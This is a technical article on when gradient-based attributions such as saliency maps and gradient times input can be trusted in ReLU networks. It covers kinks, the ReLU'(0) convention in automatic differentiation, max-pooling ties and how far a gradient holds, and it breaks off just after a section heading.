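# Reliability of gradient-based explanations in piecewise-linear networks

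## What a gradient tells you about a network made of linear pieces

A gradient-based explanation is a list of scores meant to show which parts of an input, or of a neural network, produced the network's output. The network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The derivative of one output score with respect to one pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes slightly, and the score's gradient is the list of its derivatives with respect to every pixel. Training software already computes gradients to adjust a network's weights, so this kind of explanation takes very little extra computation.

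The gradient describes how the score responds to slight changes in the input, but people who ask for an explanation usually have a large change in mind, such as removing the dog from the picture. In many networks the gradient stays constant over a small set of inputs and then jumps to another value, and a large change may cross a great many of these jumps.

### Units, regions and kinks

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result z through an activation function. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the record of which units are on and off for a given input the activation pattern. Across all inputs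 that share a pattern, each unit either always returns z or always returns zero, so the network's output is a single linear function of the input plus a constant. Such a set of inputs is a linear region, the surface where the slope changes between regions is a kink, and the whole network is piecewise linear.

Two units are enough to show this. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, made up a lender's model that takes an applicant's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns an approval score and a premium:

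- score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + 1.0 × income + 3)
- premium = ReLU(2.0 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

One applicant's inputs moved in a straight line from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50. The score unit switches on one third of the way along the line and the premium unit switches off at two thirds, so the line passes through three linear regions.

| Age | Units that are on | Gradient of the score (age, income) | Gradient of the premium (age, income) |
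|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 23⅓ | premium | (0, 0) | (2.0, −1.3) |
| 23⅓ to 26⅔ | both | (−1.7, 1.0) | (2.0, −1.3) |
| 26⅔ to 30 | score | (−1.7, 1.0) | (0, 0) |

At age 21, the gradient of the score is zero for both inputs. This is exactly right within the first region, where a small raise doesn't change the score, but it doesn't show that the score reaches 2 by age 30.

Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write the network inside one region as Tx + t, where x is the input, T a matrix of slopes and t a vector of constants. T is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows that belong to inactive units set to zero, and the rows of T are the gradients. The gradient therefore doesn't depend on an inactive unit's incoming weights, however large they are, or on how far the unit is from switching on. Crossing a kink restores one of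 the zeroed rows or sets another to zero. The slope jumps there, but the output doesn't, because a unit contributes zero at the point where it switches.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives an upper bound of 2^N linear regions for a network with N ReLU units, one per activation pattern. Geometry often keeps the count lower. For example, three units with the same two inputs correspond to three lines in a plane, which divide it into at most seven regions rather than eight.

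### From slopes to an explanation

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to large image classifiers. They started from a linear classifier, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no such weights, so they used its gradient at a particular image as the weights of a linear approximation near that image. The result is a saliency map, which scores each input feature using the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For colour photographs, they kept the largest absolute derivative among a pixel's red, green and blue values. Computing the map takes one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from output to input, as in training.

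In a piecewise-linear network their approximation is an equality as far as the nearest kink. Past the kink it guarantees nothing.

The early maps contained information about where objects were. In a 2013 image-recognition contest, Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects. They trained their network on labels alone and had an error of 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winner, whose training was not restricted to labels, had an error of 29.9%. Later work gave reasons to distrust the maps' finer detail. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) put a 10 × 10 patch of random noise in the same corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and trained a convolutional network on these images. The patch could not help with classification, and accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps still gave it nonzero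 scores.

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret it as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. It therefore compares the input with one of all zeros, whereas a plain saliency map makes no comparison. In the lender's model, an applicant aged 30 with an income of 50 has an approval score of 2. Age receives 30 × −1.7 = −51 and income receives 50 × 1.0 = 50, for a total of −1. An all-zero applicant would score 3, so the true difference is also −1. The estimate is correct here because the score unit is on for both applicants. At age 20 and an income of 30, the unit is off, so both features receive 0, although the true difference is −3.

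In a ReLU network without biases, the constant t is zero in every region, so these products sum to the output at every input where the gradient exists. Sarpong and Commey (2026) are therefore slightly too strict when they say, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the products add up to the full difference only when the model is linear. But most networks have biases, and in those networks the gap can be as large as it is for the 20-year-old.

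### A function with one kink

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reduced the trouble to one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The one-kink function f has a ReLU that is on below x = 1, where f(x) = x and the slope is 1, and off above x = 1, where the output stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Since x is the only input, it must get all the credit for that rise. The gradient gives it none, and neither does gradient times input, because 2 × 0 = 0.

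The formula comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who credit the phenomenon to the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. That paper describes a small network in which both gradients are zero because a ReLU is off, even though turning it off lowered the output from 0.5 to 0.1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-input example closer to the one-kink function. It is the main paper on DeepLIFT, which scores features by their difference from a reference input instead of by derivatives. In the example, the output rises with the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either one alone to 0 leaves the output unchanged because the other keeps the sum at 1. Removing one feature at a time would therefore miss both, so the problem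 is not limited to derivatives.

The zero gradient at x = 2 correctly describes the effect of small changes, since lowering x to 1.5 leaves the output at 1. The mistake is to use it to judge the effect of moving x from 0 to 2, which it hides. The same mistake can also exaggerate an effect. At x = 0.5 the slope is 1, and extending it to x = 2 predicts an output of 2, twice the true value.

### Four problems that look alike

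At least four different things can go wrong with a gradient, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

At x = 1 the one-kink function has slope 1 on the left and slope 0 on the right, so it has no derivative there. Software still has to return a number. It usually sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, which makes the reported gradient at x = 1 zero as well. Sundararajan and colleagues note that in networks of ReLUs and pooling layers, the points where the gradient is discontinuous have measure zero. An input drawn at random from a continuous range would therefore almost never land on one.

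When many kinks lie close together, the derivative exists but differs between neighbouring inputs. Even a single kink can produce odd scores. Shrikumar and colleagues take a ReLU with a bias of −10. Just below x = 10, gradient times input gives x a score of 0. Just above, it gives x slightly more than 10 and the bias −10, though the output is barely above zero. Depth can multiply the kinks quickly. In a worked example from Huchette and colleagues, one layer of four ReLUs turns an input between 0 and 1 into a zigzag with slopes 4, −4, 2.5 and −10, and the output stays between 0 and 1. A second identical layer splits each of the four segments into four. Ten layers, or forty units, give more than a million segments, and the slope changes sign from each segment to the next. A gradient taken there is exact but practically useless. Those weights were hand-picked, and a trained network need not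 look like this, but gradients in trained networks can also shatter, varying between nearby inputs almost like white noise.

*Saturation* occurs when the gradient at a point is zero or very small, although a larger change to the input would change the output. One kink is enough to cause it, and the gradient may still be stable. The one-kink function has slope 0 everywhere above x = 1, so the average gradient over a small neighbourhood of x = 2 is also 0. Noise and saturation therefore need different treatment. Saturation can also occur without ReLU. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) point to sigmoid and tanh units, older S-shaped activation functions whose slopes are close to zero at both ends.

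*Smooth curvature.* A function can have a derivative everywhere and still bend sharply between the input and the point of comparison. Softplus is a smooth curve whose parameter β sets how sharp the bend is. If it replaces the ReLU in the one-kink function, then at β = 10 the output still rises by exactly 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the derivative at x = 2 is about 0.00005. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses softplus to make the same point about language models. Its remedy adds second derivatives, which measure curvature, and a measure of how masking a word changes the prediction. Second derivatives are all zero inside a linear region, so they cannot help there. They also do little for the smoothed function, since the first and second derivatives at x = 2 together account for only about 0.001 of the change of 1. Curvature corrections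 work when the bend is near the input and gentle enough for a parabola to approximate.

A noisy saliency map alone does not show which of these problems is present, if any. In 2019, Kim and colleagues found three explanations in the literature: the network really does rely on scattered pixels, its gradient jumps, or its score saturates. They objected that researchers had built many methods on the last two without rigorously verifying either. They argued instead that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs because the network does not filter them out in the forward pass. The random patch is decent evidence for this in the small networks they trained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, still describe it as a hypothesis.

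### Which networks have kinks

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that composing piecewise-linear functions gives another piecewise-linear function, so a network is piecewise linear if each of its layers is. Convolutional and fully connected layers are linear, and so are the skip connections that carry a signal past intermediate layers. Max pooling keeps the largest of a group of values and has a kink wherever two values tie for largest. Once training is over, batch normalisation rescales its inputs by constants. An ordinary ReLU image classifier is therefore piecewise linear up to its class scores. The final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is not piecewise linear, and Simonyan and colleagues avoided it by taking the gradient of the score.

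Language models are mostly a different case. Two training studies from November 2026, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) and *LACCO* (2026), both use the design of Meta's Llama models, and hardly a layer in it is piecewise linear. The feed-forward layers compute

W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

where each W is a weight matrix and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of ReLU, as is GELU, which many earlier language models used. Even with ReLU in its place the layer would not be piecewise linear, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on x. Products cause trouble of their own. If a = 3 and b = 2, gradient times input gives each factor of a × b a score of 6, for a total of 12, when setting both to zero removes only 6.

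Normalisation also makes the function curved. RMSNorm, the version in these models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, scaling the vector up or down leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input, summed over the vector's entries, is zero whatever the result is.

Saturation can also occur in attention, the part of the model that uses a softmax to decide how much each word draws on the others. If an attention head, one of the many units that do this, puts 99.995% of its weight on one of two words, the derivative of that weight with respect to the gap between the two words' scores is about 0.00005. Yet reversing the gap would move nearly all the weight to the other word. This happens even though the softmax is smooth and has no kinks. *AtP* (2024) identified this saturation as a source of missed components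 in attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of what replacing an internal activation would do. Its fix was to recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only for the steps after it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) also checks the straight-line approximation component by component, and adds a second-order correction where a reliability score is poor.

### The order of work

It makes sense to first check which value the software returned for the derivative at any kink, because an explanation based on a library's convention won't explain the network. The next step is to check whether the gradient holds far enough from the input to cover the change that needs explaining. If it doesn't, one can average gradients over noisy copies of the input or along a path from a baseline, as integrated gradients does, or smooth the network. The saliency map also needs to be tested with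 random weights in place of the learned ones. If it looks the same, it cannot reflect what the network learned.

Attribution patching applies the same straight-line approximation to internal components, so a wrong score there can lead to a wrong account of how the model works. The most direct check is to change the component, rerun the model and see whether the output changes as the gradient predicted. This check also takes the most compute. A backward pass scores every component at once, while each intervention needs its own run, so in a large model researchers often use the gradient to choose which interventions to try.

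## Checking which derivative the software used at a kink

Training libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies a stored derivative formula to each elementary operation in the network, such as addition, multiplication or ReLU, and combines the results with the chain rule. This procedure doesn't check whether a derivative exists, so when a ReLU's input is exactly zero, the formula still returns some value s.

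Any s from 0 to 1 is mathematically justified because it is a subgradient of ReLU at zero, meaning the slope of a straight line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX use 0. This choice matters only at the kink, whereas guided backpropagation, another way to make saliency maps, changes the ReLU rule everywhere.

### What the choice does to simple functions

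In the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input to the ReLU is exactly zero at x = 1. If the software sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to s, the chain rule multiplies s by two minus signs, so the reported gradient is also s. The default s = 0 matches the slope of the flat side, where x > 1, and s = 1 matches the slope of the rising side, where x < 1. Either value is acceptable, but someone who reads the 0 as "x has no effect here" has unknowingly described only the flat side.

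The reported gradient can also be wrong where the derivative exists. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), taken from a 2018 paper by Sham Kakade and Jason Lee. The expression equals x for every x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0 both ReLUs receive zero and each contributes s, so the software reports a slope of 2s, which is 0 instead of 1 under the default s = 0.

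Setting s to 0.5 gives the correct gradient in this example but not in others. Applying ReLU twice gives the same output as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x. But its reported gradient at zero is s² + s, which is 0.75 when s is 0.5, instead of the correct value of 1.

| Function | Point | True slope | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | x = 1 | none (1 on the left, 0 on the right) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
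| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | x = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) | x = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |

### Why the choice should not matter, and why it can

Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, start from a theorem that backpropagation through a ReLU network returns the true gradient at almost every setting of the weights. This holds for any value s used for ReLU’(0), even one outside the range from 0 to 1. The exceptions lie on a finite number of smooth surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space of weights, so they have measure zero, as kinks do among inputs. A companion result shows that if the starting weights and the step size are random, then with probability one the whole training run is the same for every s.

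Confining wrong gradients to a set of measure zero is reassuring only when inputs are drawn from a continuous range. A 32-bit format can store about four billion different numbers. Any finite set has measure zero, so the theorem allows the gradient to be wrong at every number the machine can store. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that computes x plus a constant but, at every storable x, reports a wrong derivative that the programmer can choose in advance. The program is contrived, since it needs a kink at each of those numbers.

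Rounding causes the problem in ordinary networks. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart. If a unit adds terms close to 1 in size and they almost cancel, the computed sum can be exactly zero when the true sum is not. Rounding in effect gives the theorem's infinitely thin surfaces some thickness. With 64-bit numbers, the spacing is about 10⁻¹⁶ and the thickness nearly disappears.

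### How often it happened

Bertoin and colleagues noticed the effect in a small experiment, in which they trained two networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both networks had the same random starting weights and saw the same images in the same order, but one used s = 0 and the other s = 1. Their weights were identical for 64 iterations. At iteration 65, a unit in the first hidden layer received an input of exactly zero, and the sum of the absolute differences between the weights jumped from zero to more than 1 and kept growing. A slow build-up of rounding errors would have produced differences from the start. A repeat of the s = 0 run matched the original throughout, and at 64-bit precision the networks with s = 0 and s = 1 no longer diverged.

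To find out how common such points are, they drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and compared the gradients for s = 0 and s = 1 over all of MNIST. The choice of s changed at least one gradient for every draw at 16 bits, for 40% of draws at 32 bits and for none at 64 bits. The rates at 16 and 32 bits were higher for wider and deeper networks and for larger sets of images. At 64 bits they found no cases even with 1,024 units per layer.

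A draw counted toward the 40% if even one mini-batch (the small group of images behind one gradient) gave different results, so the chance for any one gradient was far lower. Bertoin and colleagues report that the results differed in 0.0002% of mini-batches at 32 bits. That is hard to reconcile with the 40%, because one such mini-batch in each of 400 draws would exceed that share even if every mini-batch held just one image. It is safer to conclude only that such cases were rare. When the two gradients did differ at 32 bits, the median difference was 25 times the size of the s = 0 gradient.

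The original paper also claimed that s markedly affected how well networks learned. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, reports that a 2023 erratum found this effect considerably weaker. But Martorella and Ramírez (2023), in *[Re]: Numerical Influence of ReLU'(0) on Backpropagation*, trained several kinds of network at 16 and 32 bits and again ended with different weights for different values of s.

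### Weights are not pixels

All of this evidence concerns gradients with respect to weights, whereas a saliency map is a gradient with respect to the input. The backward pass to the input multiplies by the same s at the same units, so the choice of s can change a saliency map too. But the percentages don't apply to saliency maps, because the 1,000 draws were untrained networks, each checked on tens of thousands of images, while someone explaining a prediction usually has one trained network and one image.

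The theory that Lee and colleagues developed for stored numbers doesn't carry over either. They proved that if every unit has its own bias, automatic differentiation returns the true weight gradient wherever one exists. The proof relies on the bias because, when a unit receives exactly zero, a slight change to its bias pushes it off the kink in either direction without changing the other units in its layer. If the output still has a derivative at that point, it can't depend on this unit to first order, so the backward pass multiplies s by zero.

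But changing a picture changes the inputs and leaves the biases fixed. With biases, the earlier example becomes ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂). If both biases are 0, the output has a kink in b₁ at x = 0, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply there. The slope with respect to x is still 1, and the software still returns 0. The guarantee also excludes convolutional layers, even for weight gradients, because they use one bias for many positions in the image.

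Lee and colleagues also bounded the share of weight settings that put a network with such biases on a kink. For one input, the share is at most the number of kinks in the activation functions divided by the number of values the format can store. With 768 ReLUs, the size of the network in the 1,000 draws, the bound is about 1 in 5.6 million at 32 bits and 1.2% at 16 bits. Across 60,000 images, the 32-bit bound is about 1% of weight settings, well below 40%. The two results are consistent because the bound treats all storable values as equally likely and assumes exact arithmetic once the weights are fixed, which leaves out the rounding inside the sums.

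### Where exact zeros come from in an explanation

Some zeros are exact rather than the result of rounding. Background pixels in an MNIST digit have the value 0, so if a first-layer unit has no bias and receives input only from the background, its weighted sum is exactly zero whatever its weights are. The software's convention for the derivative at zero then determines what gradient the unit passes back to those pixels.

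When a single black pixel (p = 0) feeds ReLU(2p), the relevant slope is 2 because the pixel can only get brighter. Setting s = 1 gives this slope, while the default gives 0. For ReLU(−2p), brightening the pixel doesn't change the output, so the default is right and s = 1 wrongly gives −2. A layer usually contains weights of both signs, so no single s is right for all of them. Gradient times input avoids the problem in this case because it multiplies the derivative by the pixel value, which is 0.

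Many bias-free convolutions feed a batch normalisation layer, which usually shifts a zero output to some other value before it reaches the ReLU, so the value to inspect is the ReLU's input. If image preparation subtracts an average colour from each pixel, the patches that become 0 are those of exactly that colour rather than black ones.

Interventions also create zeros. Ablating a unit means setting its value to zero to see what changes. If a researcher does this just before the ReLU, the unit sits on its kink, where the default blocks any gradient through it and s = 1 lets all of it pass. Ablation after the ReLU can have the same effect one layer later, if a unit there has no bias and all its inputs are ablated. In the extreme case, the input is an all-black image and the ReLU network has no biases, so every unit in every layer receives zero. The default then returns a gradient of zero for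 every pixel, even if the network is an excellent classifier, while s = 1 returns the product of all the weight matrices, as if there were no ReLUs.

### Ties in max pooling

When several values tie for largest in max pooling, the software needs a rule for assigning the gradient. For four equal values, common libraries use (1, 0, 0, 0), which assigns the whole gradient to the first position. Boustany compared this rule with one that splits the gradient equally, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Such ties occur in uniform areas of an image, where neighbouring positions produce the same number.

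Boustany drew 1,000 sets of random weights for VGG11, a convolutional network, and used CIFAR-10 photographs to count the differences between the two rules that exceeded a threshold for rounding noise. Such differences appeared with every set of weights at 16 and 32 bits, but with none at 64 bits. At 32 bits, they appeared in about 47% of mini-batches, far more often than the ReLU cases that Bertoin and colleagues counted, though in a different network. Networks trained with the two rules reached the same test accuracy.

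These are again weight gradients, which can agree even when the pixel gradients used in saliency maps differ. In one of Boustany's examples, four pixels of value 1.4 are all multiplied by the same weight t before the maximum is taken. The derivative with respect to t is 1.4 under both rules, apart from an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, because it doesn't matter which of the four identical pixels supplies it. The derivatives with respect to the pixels are (t, 0, 0, 0) under one rule and t/4 for each pixel under the other, and higher precision would not remove this difference. The agreement at 64 bits therefore doesn't show that saliency maps are reliable. In those maps, a bright dot at the top left of each pooling window may come from the order in which the library reads the values.

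Many ties in max pooling don't affect the gradient map. When pooling follows a ReLU and every unit in a window is off, the values tie at zero, but the gradient goes to a unit that is off and stops there. When a tie between positive values does affect the map, splitting the gradient equally among the tied units is the better convention because it gives identical pixels identical shares.

### Running the check

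This check is unnecessary for models with no kinks, such as language models built on SiLU or GELU. For other models, it takes a few extra passes.

1. Run the input through the model at its usual precision and count the exact zeros entering each ReLU. Zeros leaving a ReLU don't count, because every unit that is off produces one.
2. At each unit that received a zero, look at the derivative of the score with respect to the unit's output, which the backward pass computes anyway. If it is zero at all of these units, s has nothing to act on and cannot change the map.
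3. Otherwise, compute the map with s = 0, 0.5 and 1. Bertoin and colleagues give a formula that needs no change to the library: replace ReLU(x) with ReLU(x) + s(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x). The expression in brackets is always zero, so the model's output stays the same, but the reported derivative at zero becomes s.
4. Convert the weights and the input to 64 bits, then repeat the count and the three maps.
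5. If the model has max pooling, compute the map once more with tied values sharing the gradient equally.

It also helps to compute one of the maps twice with identical settings. Some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, so identical runs can differ slightly. Differences between maps are worth attention only if they are larger than this run-to-run variation.

The count in step 1 is necessary even if the three maps agree. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, which has a kink at zero, but its reported gradient there is s − s = 0 for every s. Comparing maps would therefore miss the kink, but step 2 detects it because both units receive zero and the output has a nonzero derivative with respect to each unit's output. For networks in which every unit has its own bias, Lee and colleagues proved that this combination occurs exactly when the output has no derivative with respect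 to the weights. For derivatives with respect to pixels, it is only a warning sign, as the identity example shows.

If the maps differ at 32 bits but agree at 64, and the zeros are gone, rounding caused the disagreement and the 64-bit map is the one to use. If the zeros and the disagreement both remain at 64 bits, they come from the image, an ablation or the architecture, and more precision won't help. In that case, it is better to set aside the gradient for the affected units or pixels and measure how the score changes when the change of interest is made directly, for example by brightening the blank patch or restoring part of the ablated unit's value.

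## Measuring how far a gradient holds

Once the software has returned the correct derivative, the next step is to find how far from the input it holds. That distance depends on where units switch on or off and how much the slope changes when they do.

### The distance to the nearest kink

A unit switches when its pre-activation z, the sum that enters its ReLU, reaches zero. As long as z is a linear function of the input, the distance to that point is

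distance = |z| / ‖∇z‖

where ‖∇z‖ is the length of z's gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared derivatives. In the one-kink function at x = 2, the ReLU receives z = 1 − x = −1 and the derivative of z is −1. The distance is 1, and the kink is indeed at x = 1.

For a unit deep in a network, this distance is only a first-order estimate, because an earlier unit may switch first and change the formula for z. But Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) proved in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that the smallest of these distances over all hidden units is exact, because every unit's formula holds until some unit switches.

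In the lender's model, at age 21 and an income of 32, the score unit has z = −0.7 and a gradient of length 1.97, so its kink is 0.36 away. The premium unit's kink is 1.4 away. The gradient therefore holds for any change shorter than 0.36, with age in years and income in thousands of dollars. Measuring income in dollars would give a different distance. This is the distance in the worst direction, where the applicant gets younger and richer at once. Along the original line, where income rises by 2 for each year of age, the score unit doesn't switch until age 23⅓, a distance of 5.2.

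A change in a known direction is also easier to check. Each linear region is convex, so if two inputs have the same activation pattern, the gradient holds along the whole straight line between them. If the patterns differ, repeatedly halving the line locates the first point where the pattern changes. Finding the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction takes more computation, because it needs the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to the input. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola computed these gradients exactly by running about as many altered copies of the input through the network as the input has features, and used a random subset for large photographs.

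The first switch doesn't always change the slope. In the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), two units switch at once and the slope stays the same. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a more general case, in which a whole layer is off and units before it can switch without affecting the output. The gradient therefore holds at least as far as the nearest switch, and may hold much farther.

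### A thousand kinks can be harmless or ruinous

The tent map needs only two ReLUs:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

Between 0 and 1, a two-unit tent function rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2, then falls back to 0 with slope −2. Feeding its output into another copy doubles both the number of pieces and their steepness, much as composition multiplies the pieces of the zigzag from Huchette and colleagues. Ten copies use 20 units and have 1,024 pieces, with slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024, while the output stays between 0 and 1. Every input in this range is within 1/2,048 of a kink where the slope reverses.

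Compare this with a single layer of 1,000 units:

g(x) = [ReLU(x − 0.001) + ReLU(x − 0.002) + … + ReLU(x − 1)] / 1,000

It has about as many kinks between 0 and 1, but each one raises the slope by only 0.001, and the graph is close to the parabola x²/2. At x = 0.5 the slope is 0.5, and it takes about 50 kinks in either direction to change the slope by 10%.

So neither the distance to the nearest kink nor the number of linear regions is enough on its own to tell whether a gradient is useful. Counting regions is also difficult. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts them exactly within a bounded set of inputs by moving from each region to its neighbours and using linear programming to find the boundaries. Random sampling takes less computation but, as the paper points out, can miss small regions, especially near the boundary between two classes. An exact count measures a function's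 complexity well, but it would barely distinguish g from the ten tent maps.

### Shattered gradients in untrained networks

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, measured how much gradients vary across inputs in networks with random weights. Their simplest networks had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and they computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed like a random walk, since each unit that switches on adds one small random weight to it, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise. A 50-layer residual network, which has skip connections, fell in between.

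Balduzzi and colleagues explain the correlation between gradients at two inputs by counting paths through the network. The gradient of the output with respect to a unit L layers below it is a sum over all the paths connecting them. A path is open if every ReLU along it is on, and each open path contributes the product of its weights. When the weights are independent and average zero, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the two gradients correlate only through paths that are open for both inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if each unit were on at random, independently for the two inputs. Each layer then leaves half of the paths open for each input but only a quarter open for both, which halves the correlation. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

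A skip connection gives the gradient a path that no ReLU can block. In each layer, this path contributes 1 to both the variance of the gradient and the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs, while the ReLU branch adds 1 to the variance and only 1/2 to the covariance. The correlation is therefore multiplied by 1.5/2 = 3/4 in each layer, which leaves about 0.06 after ten layers. Batch normalisation slows the decline much further by shrinking the later branches relative to the skip connections. If the network also multiplies each branch by a small constant β, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers and β = 0.1, the model predicts a typical correlation of 0.7.

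The coin-toss assumption can't hold for very close inputs, since two inputs in the same linear region have identical gradients however deep the network is. The formulas describe typical pairs of inputs and don't give the distance at which two inputs' gradients begin to differ.

The assumption also depends on the network's design. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher, 2018) showed that in wide random ReLU networks without biases or normalisation, the signals from any two inputs become more similar with each layer. By the paper's formula, signals that start at 90° to each other are 71° apart after one layer and about 29° apart after ten. More units are then on for both inputs, and using these angles in the path count gives a gradient correlation of about 0.03 after ten layers instead of 0.001. The deep plain networks whose gradients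 looked like white noise used centring or batch normalisation, which keeps the fraction of units that are on for both inputs near a quarter.

Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern with CIFAR-10 photographs and convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, which were also untrained. In the plain networks, similarities between the gradients of different images disappeared quickly with depth, while in the residual networks they were still visible at 50 layers. The researchers say that their analysis applies at initialisation and that shattering should decrease during training, and they leave the effect on training as an open problem.

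### Measurements in trained networks

The most direct measurements came nine years later, when Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders in *How Local Is Local Enough?* These networks turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers moved each picture a short distance in some direction and compared the actual change in the embedding with the change that the derivatives predicted. The size ratio is the average squared length of the actual change divided by that of the predicted change, and the mean cosine measures how well the two changes agree in direction. Both approach 1 as the step shrinks to zero. The departure scale is the shortest distance at which either one differs from 1 by more than a set tolerance.

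The tests covered seven trained encoders on 1,000 photographs, with 2,048 random directions for each. Distances are root-mean-square averages over the picture, measured in gray levels, where one gray level is one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale for pixel values. At a tolerance of 10%, the median departure scale ranged from 0.05 gray levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers causes an error of about 0.29 gray levels, so in six of the seven encoders the prediction typically fails at a distance smaller than the image file's rounding error. Even at a tolerance of 50%, the median was below one gray level in those six.

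The prediction held over an even shorter range in the direction where the derivatives predict the largest response. In every encoder, the embeddings of at least 90% of the images departed from the prediction before the change in that direction reached 0.1 gray levels. From the start, the embedding moved less than predicted, while in random directions it first moved further than predicted and then less far.

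These distances are much smaller than the changes people want explained. If a dog fills a quarter of a picture and blanking it out shifts each of its pixels by 60 gray levels, the root-mean-square change across the picture is 30 gray levels. ResNet-50, an ordinary ReLU network, has a median departure scale of at most 0.16, nearly 200 times smaller. The comparison is rough because removing a dog does not change the picture in a random direction, and a saliency map explains one class score rather than a whole embedding.

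Smooth curvature can also limit how far a gradient holds. ViT-S/16, which uses the smooth activation function GELU, had a departure scale in the same range as ResNet-50's, 0.12 to 0.16 gray levels. Crossing a single kink may have little effect. Szymkowiak and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and Wu, who found that the gradient changes little between neighbouring regions, as it does in g. Many small changes seem to add up, whether they come from kinks or from smooth curvature.

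Training removes the effect of depth. In residual networks for CIFAR-10 with random weights, the departure scale fell in inverse proportion to the number of layers, but after training it was nearly the same at every depth. This partly supports the 2017 expectation, although the range over which a gradient holds can still be short.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) found that training increased the distance over which the straight-line approximation holds in small networks for handwritten digits. Before training, the approximation kept a cosine above 0.95 for distances of 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction. After training, it did so up to about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive. The test used 50 images, and its distances aren't in gray levels, so they can't be compared with the encoder results.

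To enlarge the linear regions around training examples, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) adds a term to the training objective that pushes the nearest region boundaries away from each example. But a larger region does not always make the gradient more informative. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which networks lost many of their regions and became nearly piecewise constant. In such a saturated network, the gradient holds over a long distance but is close to zero.

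### Why saliency maps look noisy

Kim and colleagues collected three explanations in 2019 and added a fourth. Their predictions differ, so researchers can test the four explanations separately.

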